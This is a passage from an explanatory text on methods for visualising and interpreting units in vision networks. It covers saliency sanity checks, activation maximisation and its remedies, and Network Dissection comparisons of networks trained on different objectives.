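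The copy is good only if there are many filters relative to the number of pixels each one covers. Convolutional filters are small, so a modest number is enough. Nie and colleagues found that a convolutional layer with 64 random filters gave a clearer picture of a cat than a fully connected layer with 70,000 random units. In an untrained VGG-16, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the cat in fine detail.

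In the trained VGG-16, both methods returned only parts of the cat's photograph. After training, first-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so regions without edges are missing from the pictures, and later layers remove more. The pictures therefore contain some information about the trained weights. But they were almost the same whichever class Nie and colleagues chose to explain, so this information is about the network's filters in general.

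### Randomising the weights on purpose

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this concern into a test for any method of highlighting pixels. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the highlighting at each stage with that from the trained network. If the highlighting shows what the network has learned, it should change substantially.

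The plain gradient passed the randomisation test, but Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation showed no change even after they had randomised the whole network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of that result to a bug in the code, which had kept the guided backpropagation pictures identical when the early layers changed. After they fixed the bug, guided backpropagation still failed the test for later layers, and the deconvnet failed in the same way. This agrees with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the early filters determine which regions remain.

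A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it learns nothing about what distinguishes a 0 from a 7. The guided backpropagation pictures changed, but they still highlighted most of the digit and looked plausible. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, gives pictures very similar to those of some popular methods.

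Whether guided backpropagation passes a sanity check depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object and its pictures looked clearly different from those for a random network. When an image shows a single object on a plain background, there is little else to highlight, so any two pictures will look alike. The grass patches resemble the images with several objects, which is another reason to take that example more seriously than a projection of a lone dog's face.

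### Comparing trained and untrained networks

These results matter most when projections serve as evidence about training. If a figure compares guided backpropagation pictures from a trained network and an untrained copy, the untrained network's pictures could easily be more detailed, because random filters return nearly everything in the patch while trained filters leave things out. A reader who takes crisp pictures as a sign of learned features would get the comparison backwards.

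The same goes for a figure that presents a new learning rule on its own. The encoder of Illing and colleagues, for instance, has four max-pooling layers. If the theory carries over to its small tiles, a deconvnet would return recognisable pieces of the input even before training. Sharp projections from the trained encoder would then not show that it had learned anything.

Architecture can also create differences that look like effects of training. A deconvnet produces clearer pictures with max pooling than without it, and guided backpropagation produces clearer pictures when a layer has more filters. The Hebbian networks of Journé and colleagues don't use the usual ReLU, so the rules in the table above don't apply directly to them.

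The problem is the projection shown beside each patch, which can make a vague crop look like a precise finding. This doesn't undermine the search for top patches, which ranks them using only forward activations and can return different patches if the weights change.

### Attribution for a single unit

Attribution methods assign each pixel a share of the credit for an output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes both randomisation tests as ways to evaluate such methods. Nearly all the tests so far concern class scores, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's swaps are the closest to a test on single units. To apply an attribution method to a unit, we replace the class score with the unit's activation at the winning position.

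Some popular methods have a problem similar to the deconvnet's. Layer-wise relevance propagation, in its common forms, passes credit down in proportion to each input's contribution and gives most or all of the weight to positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues proved that when every number in the calculation is non-negative, repeating this over many layers pushes every starting signal towards the same pattern. Choosing a different output to explain then changes little more than the map's brightness. In one of their examples, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Occlusion and methods based on the true gradient do not have this flaw.

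Integrated gradients, one of the gradient-based methods, compares the image with a baseline, such as a black image. For each pixel, it averages the gradient over a series of steps from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the pixel's total change to get the pixel's credit. The credits add up to the difference in activation between the image and the baseline. We can work this out for the 2 × 2 edge filter from the search example. Its top patch had two dark pixels on the left (0) and two bright ones on the right (5), which gave an activation of 10.

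| | Each left pixel | Each right pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | +1 | |
| Credit, black baseline (0) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Credit, grey baseline (2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

With a black baseline, the dark pixels get no credit, even though the activation would be zero if they were as bright as the others. With a grey baseline, all four pixels get equal credit. Both attributions are correct for their baselines, so two researchers can highlight different parts of the same patch without disagreeing about the unit.

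Integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values, so the image's outlines also tend to appear in the maps whatever the weights are. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network, its maps still showed the shape of a bird. But the correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative credit separately, had fallen to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

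## How does a real patch differ from an image synthesised to excite the unit?

A top patch usually contains a lot that has nothing to do with the unit's response. Another way to study a unit is to synthesise an image that excites it, by starting from noise and gradually changing the pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced this method, called activation maximisation, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They had considered using the strongest real examples, but it was unclear how many to keep or how to combine them, and hard to see which part of each example mattered.

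### The best possible input

Erhan and colleagues look for the image

x\* = argmax a(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where a(x) is the unit's activation and the norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit on the norm, there may be no best image. For example, doubling every pixel value doubles the activation of a linear unit. Many later versions replace the fixed norm with a penalty:

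x\* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here R(x) is large for images that the researcher considers implausible, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used the squared norm as R when they applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet.

For a linear unit, such as a first-layer filter before ReLU, the activation is w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the filter w and the input x. Both norms are fixed, so the activation is highest when θ is zero, and the best input is the filter itself, scaled to the allowed norm.

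For example, a filter that covers two pixels might have weights w = (3, 4). The norm of w is 5, so if inputs are limited to norm ρ = 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If the search set contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations are 3 and 4, so the top patch is (0, 1). Only the second pixel is bright in that patch, so it doesn't show that the unit also responds to the first.

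The synthetic image can mislead too. If the two pixels are never both bright in real photographs, the network never receives (0.6, 0.8) in use. Real patches also differ in norm. A patch of (2, 0) gives 6 and would rank above (0.6, 0.8), although it matches the filter less well. Scaling all patches to the same norm before ranking them removes the advantage of high-contrast patches.

### Climbing the gradient

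For a deep unit there is no such formula, so the computer searches step by step. The procedure of Erhan and colleagues is:

1. Start with random pixel values.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Use backpropagation to calculate the gradient ∂a/∂x for every pixel.
4. Multiply the gradient by a small step size and add it to the image.
5. Rescale the image to the norm ρ, for which they used the average norm of the dataset's images.
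6. Repeat from step 2 until the activation barely rises.

For the two-pixel filter, the gradient is always (3, 4). Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the loop gives:

| Step | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| Limit | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 |

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the loop can stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the activation but a quite different image would give a higher one. So Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit. To their surprise, most led to roughly the same pattern, even for third-layer units. They also showed each synthesised image to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for.

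Their small networks were trained one layer at a time, without labels, on handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. So this method, like the search for top patches, doesn't depend on how a network learned. It needs gradients only to change the image.

### Why the result looks like noise

In larger networks, the plain loop usually produces something like coloured static. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compares it to an optical illusion for the network and relates it to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people hardly notice but that make a network misclassify them.

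Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose changing one value by one grey level alters the activation by 0.001 on average. If every value changes by one level in the direction that increases the activation, the activation rises by about 150, and the image looks almost the same. A photograph is very unlikely to contain such a precise combination of tiny changes, but following the gradient produces it directly.

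The architecture also affects what the noise looks like. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 0–2, then 2–4, then 4–6. Pixels 2 and 4 each fall under two positions of the filter, but pixels 1, 3 and 5 fall under only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at every other pixel, which gives a checkerboard in two dimensions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this effect, which pooling also produces, is an important but incomplete explanation of the noise.

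These patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, according to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023). One network may therefore give cleaner synthetic images than another because it is more robust to tiny changes in its input, not because its units detect more meaningful things.

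### What each remedy adds

Researchers have tried many ways to remove the noise. Each favours some images over others, so it also affects what the final picture can show.

| Remedy | How it works | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | Penalises large pixel values | Limits contrast but allows noise |
| Total variation penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Weakens real edges and fine textures |
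| Blurring | Smooths the image at every step | Weakens real edges and fine textures |
| Jitter | Shifts, rotates or resizes the image randomly before each step | Favours patterns that survive small movements |
| Frequency-space optimisation | Adjusts waves instead of pixels | May change which local maximum the loop reaches |
| Fixed magnitude | Adjusts only the positions of the waves | Gives every image the same mix of coarse and fine detail |
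| Learned prior | Favours images that a generative model considers likely | May add content that comes from the generative model |

Two rows of four pixels show how norm penalties, total variation penalties and jitter differ. Let the smooth row be (1, 1, −1, −1) and the fine row (1, −1, 1, −1). Both have a squared norm of 4, so a norm penalty is the same for both. The total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours, is 2 for the smooth row and 6 for the fine one. A total variation penalty therefore suppresses noise, but it also suppresses real textures such as fine stripes. Jitter shifts the image. A shift of one pixel turns the fine row into its negative, so a unit that responded strongly to it may no longer respond, while broader patterns change much less.

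Researchers usually combine these remedies. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. *SALVE* (2025) still uses penalties on the norm and total variation, together with random transformations, and applies them to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Frequency-space optimisation treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of brightness to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Natural images have most of their energy in the broad waves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimise the waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that each step changes the broad waves more. This doesn't move the maxima, but it changes the path the search takes towards them. They could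 not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima.

This method works less well on newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to synthesise images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of tiles. The results had far more energy in fine detail than photographs do, a problem they did not see in older convolutional networks such as VGG.

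Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of each wave that makes up an image at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases. They chose this constraint because people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. When they removed these and a mask that fades out unimportant areas, the average class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs on both of their measures.

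A drawback of the constraint is that images synthesised for a unit that detects smooth sky and one that detects fine mesh would have identical magnitudes, although real sky and mesh have very different ones. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for instance to reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature.

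### Priors learned from photographs

A stronger remedy is to adjust the input of a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, until its output excites the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place such methods next to dataset search on a spectrum from weak to strong constraints. These methods produce the most realistic images, but it can be unclear how much comes from the unit and how much from the generative model.

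*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that weaker penalties involve a prior too. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as the prior, an assumption about which images are likely. A total variation penalty, for instance, gives smooth images a higher prior probability than detailed ones.

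They propose to sample images from a different distribution,

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly the unit influences the sample. Of all distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that 1% of photographs give an activation of 4, another 9% give 2, and the rest give 0. With β = 1, the top 1% make up 26% of the sample. With β = 2, they make up 84%. In a finite collection of photographs, raising β further eventually leaves only the top patch.

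Zhou, Luo and colleagues generate images with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. At each step, they push the image towards a higher activation. They tested this on 100 features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, tuning each method they compared to reach similar activations. Four human raters gave the images an average interpretability score of 2.92 out of 4, compared with 1.92 for images from MACO. The researchers note that a prior based on natural images can still miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

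Another diffusion method, *DEXTER* (2025), optimises a text prompt so that the image generated from it excites chosen units. Zhou, Luo and colleagues object that many internal features are too fine-grained or mixed for a prompt to describe. In *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues train a model that arranges images by how strongly they activate a target (a brain region or a network unit). They then generate new images by moving towards the high-activation end, which avoids optimising each image separately.

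*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesises an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of the unit's top patches, rather than maximising the unit's activation. To compare two sets of activations, it sorts both and matches them rank by rank. Suppose a channel that detects ears gives 0, 0, 1 and 9 at four positions in a real patch. An image covered in ears might give 9 at all four, which would be a poor match. Matching the distributions therefore discourages the repeated fragments common in other synthetic images.

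ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the images synthesised with VITAL for ImageNet classes to the intended class, but only 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of those from the frequency-space method. MACO and the frequency-space method both maximise the class score, so raising one class's score evidently often raises others even more.

VITAL relies on top patches, so anything those patches have in common may reappear in the synthetic image. If a unit detects beaks and most of its patches show birds on grass, the image could include grass. Görgün and colleagues counter this by weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they calculate with layer-wise relevance propagation. But Sixt and colleagues proved that common forms of that method depend very little on which output they are meant to explain. The weights may therefore fail to separate the beak from the grass.

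### Several facets of one unit

One best image is enough for a linear unit, but a nonlinear unit can respond to more than one pattern. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of 5x₁ and 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two pixels. Depending on where it starts, the optimisation loop can end at (1, 0) with an activation of 5 or at (0, 1) with an activation of 4. If we keep only the stronger result, as Erhan and colleagues did, we miss the second pattern.

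Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, use real images to find a unit's facets. For a hidden unit, they take the 1,000 out of 50,000 images or patches that activate it most. They group these by their activations in the network, average the 15 images nearest the centre of each group, and start the optimisation from that average. For an output unit that detects grocery stores, this gave images of rows of produce, a cashier scene and a shopfront. Starting from random noise tends to mix such facets in one image.

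However, the researcher chooses the number of groups, so asking for ten produces ten even if the unit has only one facet. Starting from an average photograph can also carry over colours and shapes that the unit ignores.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead synthesise several images at once, favouring differences between them. A single image had suggested that one unit responds to the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. The unit's top dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and even included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. But favouring differences can also add irrelevant details, so each new image needs to be checked against dataset examples.

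A unit can also respond to a continuous range of images, as complex cells in the visual cortex do. These cells prefer stripes at one orientation but respond wherever the light and dark bands fall, whereas simple cells respond to stripes at a particular orientation and position. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) points out that activation maximisation can produce the same single striped patch for both. A realistic complex cell slightly prefers one position, and the optimisation will find it even if the response stays above 80% of the maximum at every position.

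To reveal the whole range, Cadena and colleagues optimise a batch of images for high activations, a high likelihood under a model of natural images, and a large distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Maximising the average distance instead could leave half the images bunched at one position of the stripes and half at the opposite one. They increase the weight on distance as far as they can while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

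Cadena and colleagues applied this procedure to 256 units in a middle layer of VGG-19. Including the distance term at least doubled the minimum distance between images, and increased it up to 100-fold for some units. All the units were more invariant than units in a copy of the network with random weights, meaning that their images could differ more without much loss of activation. This comparison is unusually good evidence that training changed the units, because they used the same procedure on both networks and scaled the activations and distances to make them comparable.

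### Choosing between them, and comparing networks

Real patches show what excites a unit among images that actually occur, but they don't separate features that occur together. If grass always appears behind sheep, we can't tell from the patches which one matters. Synthesis can separate them, because pixels that have no effect on the unit receive no gradient. It can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in photographs. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), the dataset examples for one feature of an image-generating model had no visible theme, but synthesised images consistently had diagonal compositions.

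A drawback of synthesis is that the image may be far from anything in the data. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimised for the face area in a model of brain responses. The model predicted a response about four times as strong as for a portrait photograph, but this doesn't mean the image looked more like a face.

It helps to report where a synthetic image would rank among real ones. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for modelled neurons in the monkey visual cortex. It tests a verbal description of a neuron's preferences by generating images from the description and comparing the neuron's predicted responses to them with those to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

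To compare two training regimes, we need to use the same method on both networks. If we compare top patches from one network with synthetic images from the other, the methods alone could make them look different. The same problem arises if both sets are synthetic but one comes from MACO and the other from a diffusion model. Even with one method, adjusting the penalty for each network until its images look good could hide a real difference or create a false one.

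Using the same λ isn't always enough either. With a squared-norm penalty, the best image for a linear unit is w/(2λ). For w = (3, 4) and λ = 2.5, this is (0.6, 0.8). If another network has the same filter with weights ten times as large, the same λ gives (6, 8), which is ten times as strong. With a total variation penalty, the second network's images would get much less smoothing. One remedy is to divide each unit's activation by its activation on the top real patch before optimising. Fixing the image's norm avoids the problem for the linear unit, because multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change their direction.

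An untrained copy of the network is also a useful control. Its top patches come from real photographs, and a strong learned prior could make its synthetic images look realistic too, so natural-looking images are not evidence that a network has learned anything.

Even with identical settings, a method can't reveal a difference between networks that it doesn't measure. Cadena and colleagues found that early units in ResNet-50 were much more sensitive to the position of a texture than those in VGG-19, although the two networks were trained on the same task and have comparable accuracy. They say ordinary activation maximisation would have missed this difference.

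## What do top patches show in networks trained by backpropagation?

Most published top patches come from networks trained end to end by backpropagation, usually with labels, so these networks are the natural baseline for judging local learning. But changing the training images or the objective can change the patches even when the update rule stays the same.

### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus reported that second-layer units in their ImageNet network responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer units responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Many fourth-layer units were specific to certain classes, and their patches showed features such as dog faces or birds' legs. Fifth-layer patches showed whole objects in varied poses.

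This description summarises a random sample of units. Zeiler and Fergus did not count how many fit it, and at least one, a fifth-layer unit that seemed to respond to grass, does not. They also relied partly on the projections beside the patches, which are weaker evidence than the patches themselves.

They compared units at eight points between the 1st and 64th epochs (passes through the training images) to see when these features develop. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper ones needed 40 to 50. Two networks can therefore differ in their upper layers just because one trained for longer.

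Architecture also affects what the pictures show. When Zeiler and Fergus visualised AlexNet, they found that its first-layer filters largely missed mid-sized detail, and that its second layer contained artefacts from moving the first-layer filters four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from four to two. In this case the pictures led to a testable prediction, and the changes made the features cleaner and the network more accurate at classifying images.

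### Training on objects or on scenes

Zhou and colleagues compared the effects of training on objects and on scenes, using the two networks from their occlusion study, which share an architecture. One learned to classify 1,000 kinds of object from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The other learned to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs in the Places dataset.

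They first compared whole layers. They ran about 100,000 object photographs from ImageNet's test set and 108,000 scene photographs from another dataset, SUN, through both networks. For each layer, they took the 100 images with the highest average activation and counted how many came from ImageNet:

| Layer | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer (pool2) | 55% | 47% |
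| Second fully connected layer (fc7) | 78% | 24% |

About 48% of all the images came from ImageNet, so a layer that responds equally to both kinds should show about the same share. With only 100 images per layer, chance could easily explain the gap at pool2 but not the one at fc7. Clear differences began at the fourth convolutional layer.

Zhou and colleagues then studied individual units by showing paid online workers each unit's top 60 images, cut down to the regions that activated it. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, which workers had to reject before they could submit.

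A unit's precision is the percentage of its images that fit the theme. The comparison of types included only units with a precision above 75%, or at least 46 of the 60 images. About 60% of the units in each layer qualified.

In both networks, early units mostly responded to simple elements and colours, and later ones to more complex things. But the scene network had more units that responded to objects, although it was trained without object labels. In its last pooling layer, 15 units responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. The object network had more units that responded to parts of objects, as well as 15 that responded to dogs. This may be because objects help identify a scene, as parts help identify an object.

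Two correlations support this explanation. The number of units for each object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in SUN photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative clue.

An experiment that doesn't rely on top patches supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues took photographs that the scene network classified correctly and repeatedly removed the segment that mattered least to the correct answer, until the network misclassified what remained. The last version it classified correctly included the bed in 87% of bedrooms, but a wall in only 28%.

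### What the workers inferred

The patches that most strongly activated a unit looked alike, and the workers inferred a common theme, such as lamps. Calling the unit a lamp detector is a stronger claim, because a detector should respond to most lamps and to little else.

Suppose 2,000 of 200,000 images contain lamps, and a unit's top 60 images all show lamps. Its precision on those 60 is 100%. But if it barely responds to the other 1,940 lamp images, its hit rate, the share of lamp images it detects, is 3%. It could also respond moderately to thousands of images without lamps, and none of them would appear in the top 60.

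*Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) shows that this is a problem in practice. The most selective units it examined had poor hit rates, high false-alarm rates, or both. So did units that earlier researchers had called object detectors in networks trained on ImageNet and Places. Precision, the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, made units seem more selective than they were.

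In the scene network's last pooling layer, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, even by the workers' labels. Zhou and colleagues say that these units may reflect incomplete learning, or that the network may also represent scenes through textures or parts.

### Scoring units against labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with an automatic score. Its search set, Broden, combines existing datasets that cover 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark which pixels show the concept.

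For each unit, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarge its feature maps to the size of the images and mark every pixel above that level. The score for a concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels that are both marked and labelled) / (pixels that are marked, labelled or both)

Network Dissection scores a unit against a concept by adding up the intersection and union pixels over many images, then dividing the first total by the second. Each unit gets the label of its best-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

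That threshold is low. Suppose a unit's marked regions contain 500 pixels, lamps cover 1,000, and the two overlap in 100. The IoU is 100/1,400, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of its marked pixels are not lamps and it misses 90% of the lamp pixels.

Still, the score covers much more of a unit's behaviour than a row of patches does. AlexNet's fifth-layer feature maps have 13 × 13 positions, so 0.5% averages nearly one position per image. The score is also the same every time it is computed.

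Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used human raters to check the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained on Places. They first identified the units for which raters had accepted a description written by a person, then asked whether the automatic label also described most of each unit's top patches.

| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes | Automatic labels accepted |
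|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

The few remaining units responded to materials. These counts broadly support the progression that Zeiler and Fergus described, but also show that it is gradual. More than half of the describable third-layer units already responded to parts, objects or scenes, although Zeiler and Fergus characterised that layer by its textures.

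Part of the difference may come from labelling. People called one fourth-layer unit a window detector, while the automatic label was "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk". In both cases, the same patches would count as evidence of an object detector under one label and a simple pattern detector under the other.

### Changing the objective

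Bau and colleagues also compared networks with AlexNet or similar designs, trained on different tasks. The self-supervised tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, adding colour to grey images, and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Supervised training on Places produced the largest number of distinct concepts. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and on their project page Bau and colleagues say that none came close to supervised training.

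MIT CSAIL published a list of matches between units and concepts for each network. In the network trained on sound, 48 units matched a concept with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.04, and together they covered 21 concepts. The table compares the sound-trained network with two other self-supervised networks and a supervised one trained on Places for 1.2 million steps. All the counts are for the fifth layer, which has 256 units.

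| Training task | Matching units | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Naming scenes | 102 | 64 |
| Predicting sound | 48 | 21 |
| Learning by moving | 60 | 16 |
| Predicting the camera's own motion | 37 | 13 |

In the sound network, 37 of the 48 matching units responded to textures, including nine that responded to banded patterns. Its best car unit had an IoU of 0.06, compared with 0.19 for the best car unit in MIT CSAIL's list for the supervised network. The number of matching units can be a poor guide to variety. The network in MIT CSAIL's list for learning by moving has more of them than the sound network but covers fewer concepts, partly because at least ten of its units match "lined". In the list for camera motion, at least nine units match "veined".

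The counts depend on the cut-off. In the sound network, lowering it from 0.04 to 0.035 would raise the count from 48 to 66. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off does not change the ranking of the networks.

A bigger problem is that textures were among the hardest concepts to label. Human raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for fifth-layer texture units, compared with 75% for object units. The network they checked was supervised, but if the same holds for self-supervised networks, many of their "texture detectors" may respond to something else.

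The counts also depend on which concepts Broden includes. A unit that responds to something missing from Broden isn't counted, however consistent its patches are. The main count is of distinct concepts, so 15 units for different kinds of dog would add only one to an ImageNet network's total if they all matched "dog". This could partly explain why training on Places gave higher counts than training on ImageNet.

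These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the self-supervised networks often learned from different images. The clearest example is the colouring network, which had almost no colour detectors, but its input images contained no colour.

Supervision other than category labels can also produce object detectors. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found many in a network they trained from scratch to write captions for photographs. A caption usually names several objects in the picture, so the network still received information about objects.

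More recent models also differ mainly in their later layers. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) synthesised images for randomly chosen units in five vision transformers with the same architecture but different training data and objectives. The early layers mostly showed similar low-level patterns. In later layers, units in CLIP, which learned to match images with text, seemed to respond to recognisable things. Units in a model trained on ImageNet-21K labels, and in one trained to fill in missing parts of images, seemed to respond to textures. So training with labels did not guarantee object-like features here. These are judgements from pictures, though, and the data and the objective again changed together.

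### How the matches develop

Network Dissection can also follow a network through training. In an AlexNet learning to name Places scenes, detectors of objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one epoch. This seems much earlier than the 40 to 50 epochs that Zeiler and Fergus gave for upper layers, but the number of concepts detected kept growing long after the first epoch. MIT CSAIL's list for the fifth layer after 12,164 steps has 88 matching units but only 29 concepts. By 1.2 million steps, or about 128 epochs, there were 102 matching units and 64 concepts. Doubling the training time to 2.4 million steps changed little, with 61 concepts listed.

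The third layer was closer to its later state early in training. It matched 30 concepts after about three epochs in MIT CSAIL's list for that stage, and 38 after about 32 epochs in a later list. This fits the finding that lower layers settle first, although the snapshots for the two layers come from different times.

An even earlier snapshot shows why the number of matching units can mislead. After 1,108 steps, the network had seen only about an eighth of its training images, yet in MIT CSAIL's list for the fourth layer, 166 of 384 units (43%) already matched a concept. That is a slightly higher share than in the fifth layer of the fully trained network. But the 166 units covered only 20 concepts, and the first 19 entries are all "grass". A unit that responds to green or to fine texture could probably match "grass" without detecting grass in particular.

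Bau and colleagues found no evidence that units in the fifth layer detect textures before they come to detect objects. They do say on their project page that units change from simple concepts such as "road" to complex ones such as "car". The two statements are compatible because roads and cars both count as objects in Broden, although a road is often little more than a flat grey area.

Units can also change when the training data change. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. Of its 256 fifth-layer units, 139 kept the same label and 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. For 109 of the 117, the old and new concepts were similar in shape, texture, colour or type of object. A new label may therefore exaggerate how much the unit itself has changed.

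### Similar accuracy, different units

Layers can differ in their top patches without differing in what they can do. Bau and colleagues showed this by replacing the 256 fifth-layer units with 256 random mixtures of them. They used a rotation, which preserves all the information because it can be reversed exactly. A linear classifier could therefore do just as well with the mixtures, but the number of distinct concepts fell by 80%.

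Zhou, Bau and colleagues then retrained the later layers of a similar network, which reached 51.9% accuracy with the original units and 51.7% with the mixtures. So if a new learning rule produces a layer whose top patches look less meaningful, that layer may still contain the same information, spread differently across its units.

Top patches can also fail to show this difference. For some mixtures, such as the best match for heads, the patches looked highly consistent, but the IoU over the whole dataset was lower than for the best original unit.

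Smaller training choices also affect what units detect. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, greatly reduced the number of concepts, while accuracy went from 50.0% to 50.5%. Training without dropout, which randomly switches off units, gave more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Three networks that differed only in their random starting weights, however, had similar counts. So if a local method and its backpropagation baseline use different normalisation, that alone could change what their units detect, even if both reach the same accuracy.

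### Object-like pictures from fixed filters

A unit with object-like pictures may not have a filter that learned the object's shape. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, tested whether a network needs to learn its spatial filters. They replaced the learned spatial filters in ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, with 16 fixed 3 × 3 edge filters. Each channel passes through one of these filters. The network then computes weighted sums of the results across channels at each position, and backpropagation adjusts only the weights in those sums and in the final classifier. This version, PFNet18, has 13% as many trainable weights as ResNet18.

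| Dataset | PFNet18 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Aircraft | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Cars | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Birds | 53.0% | 58.5% |

Linse and colleagues used activation maximisation, not top patches, to visualise the units. The first block of layers gave simple repeated textures, and recognisable objects began to appear in the third and fourth blocks. The synthetic images for PFNet18's output units included a motorbike with two wheels and a saddle, and a cougar's face with eyes and ears. ResNet18's images had less distinct shapes and more texture.

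The pictures are weak evidence that PFNet18's features are better. Linse and colleagues chose them by hand, and only from networks trained on Caltech101 and Flowers102, the two datasets where PFNet18 had its largest advantage. The clearest objects also came from output units, which learn directly from the class labels.

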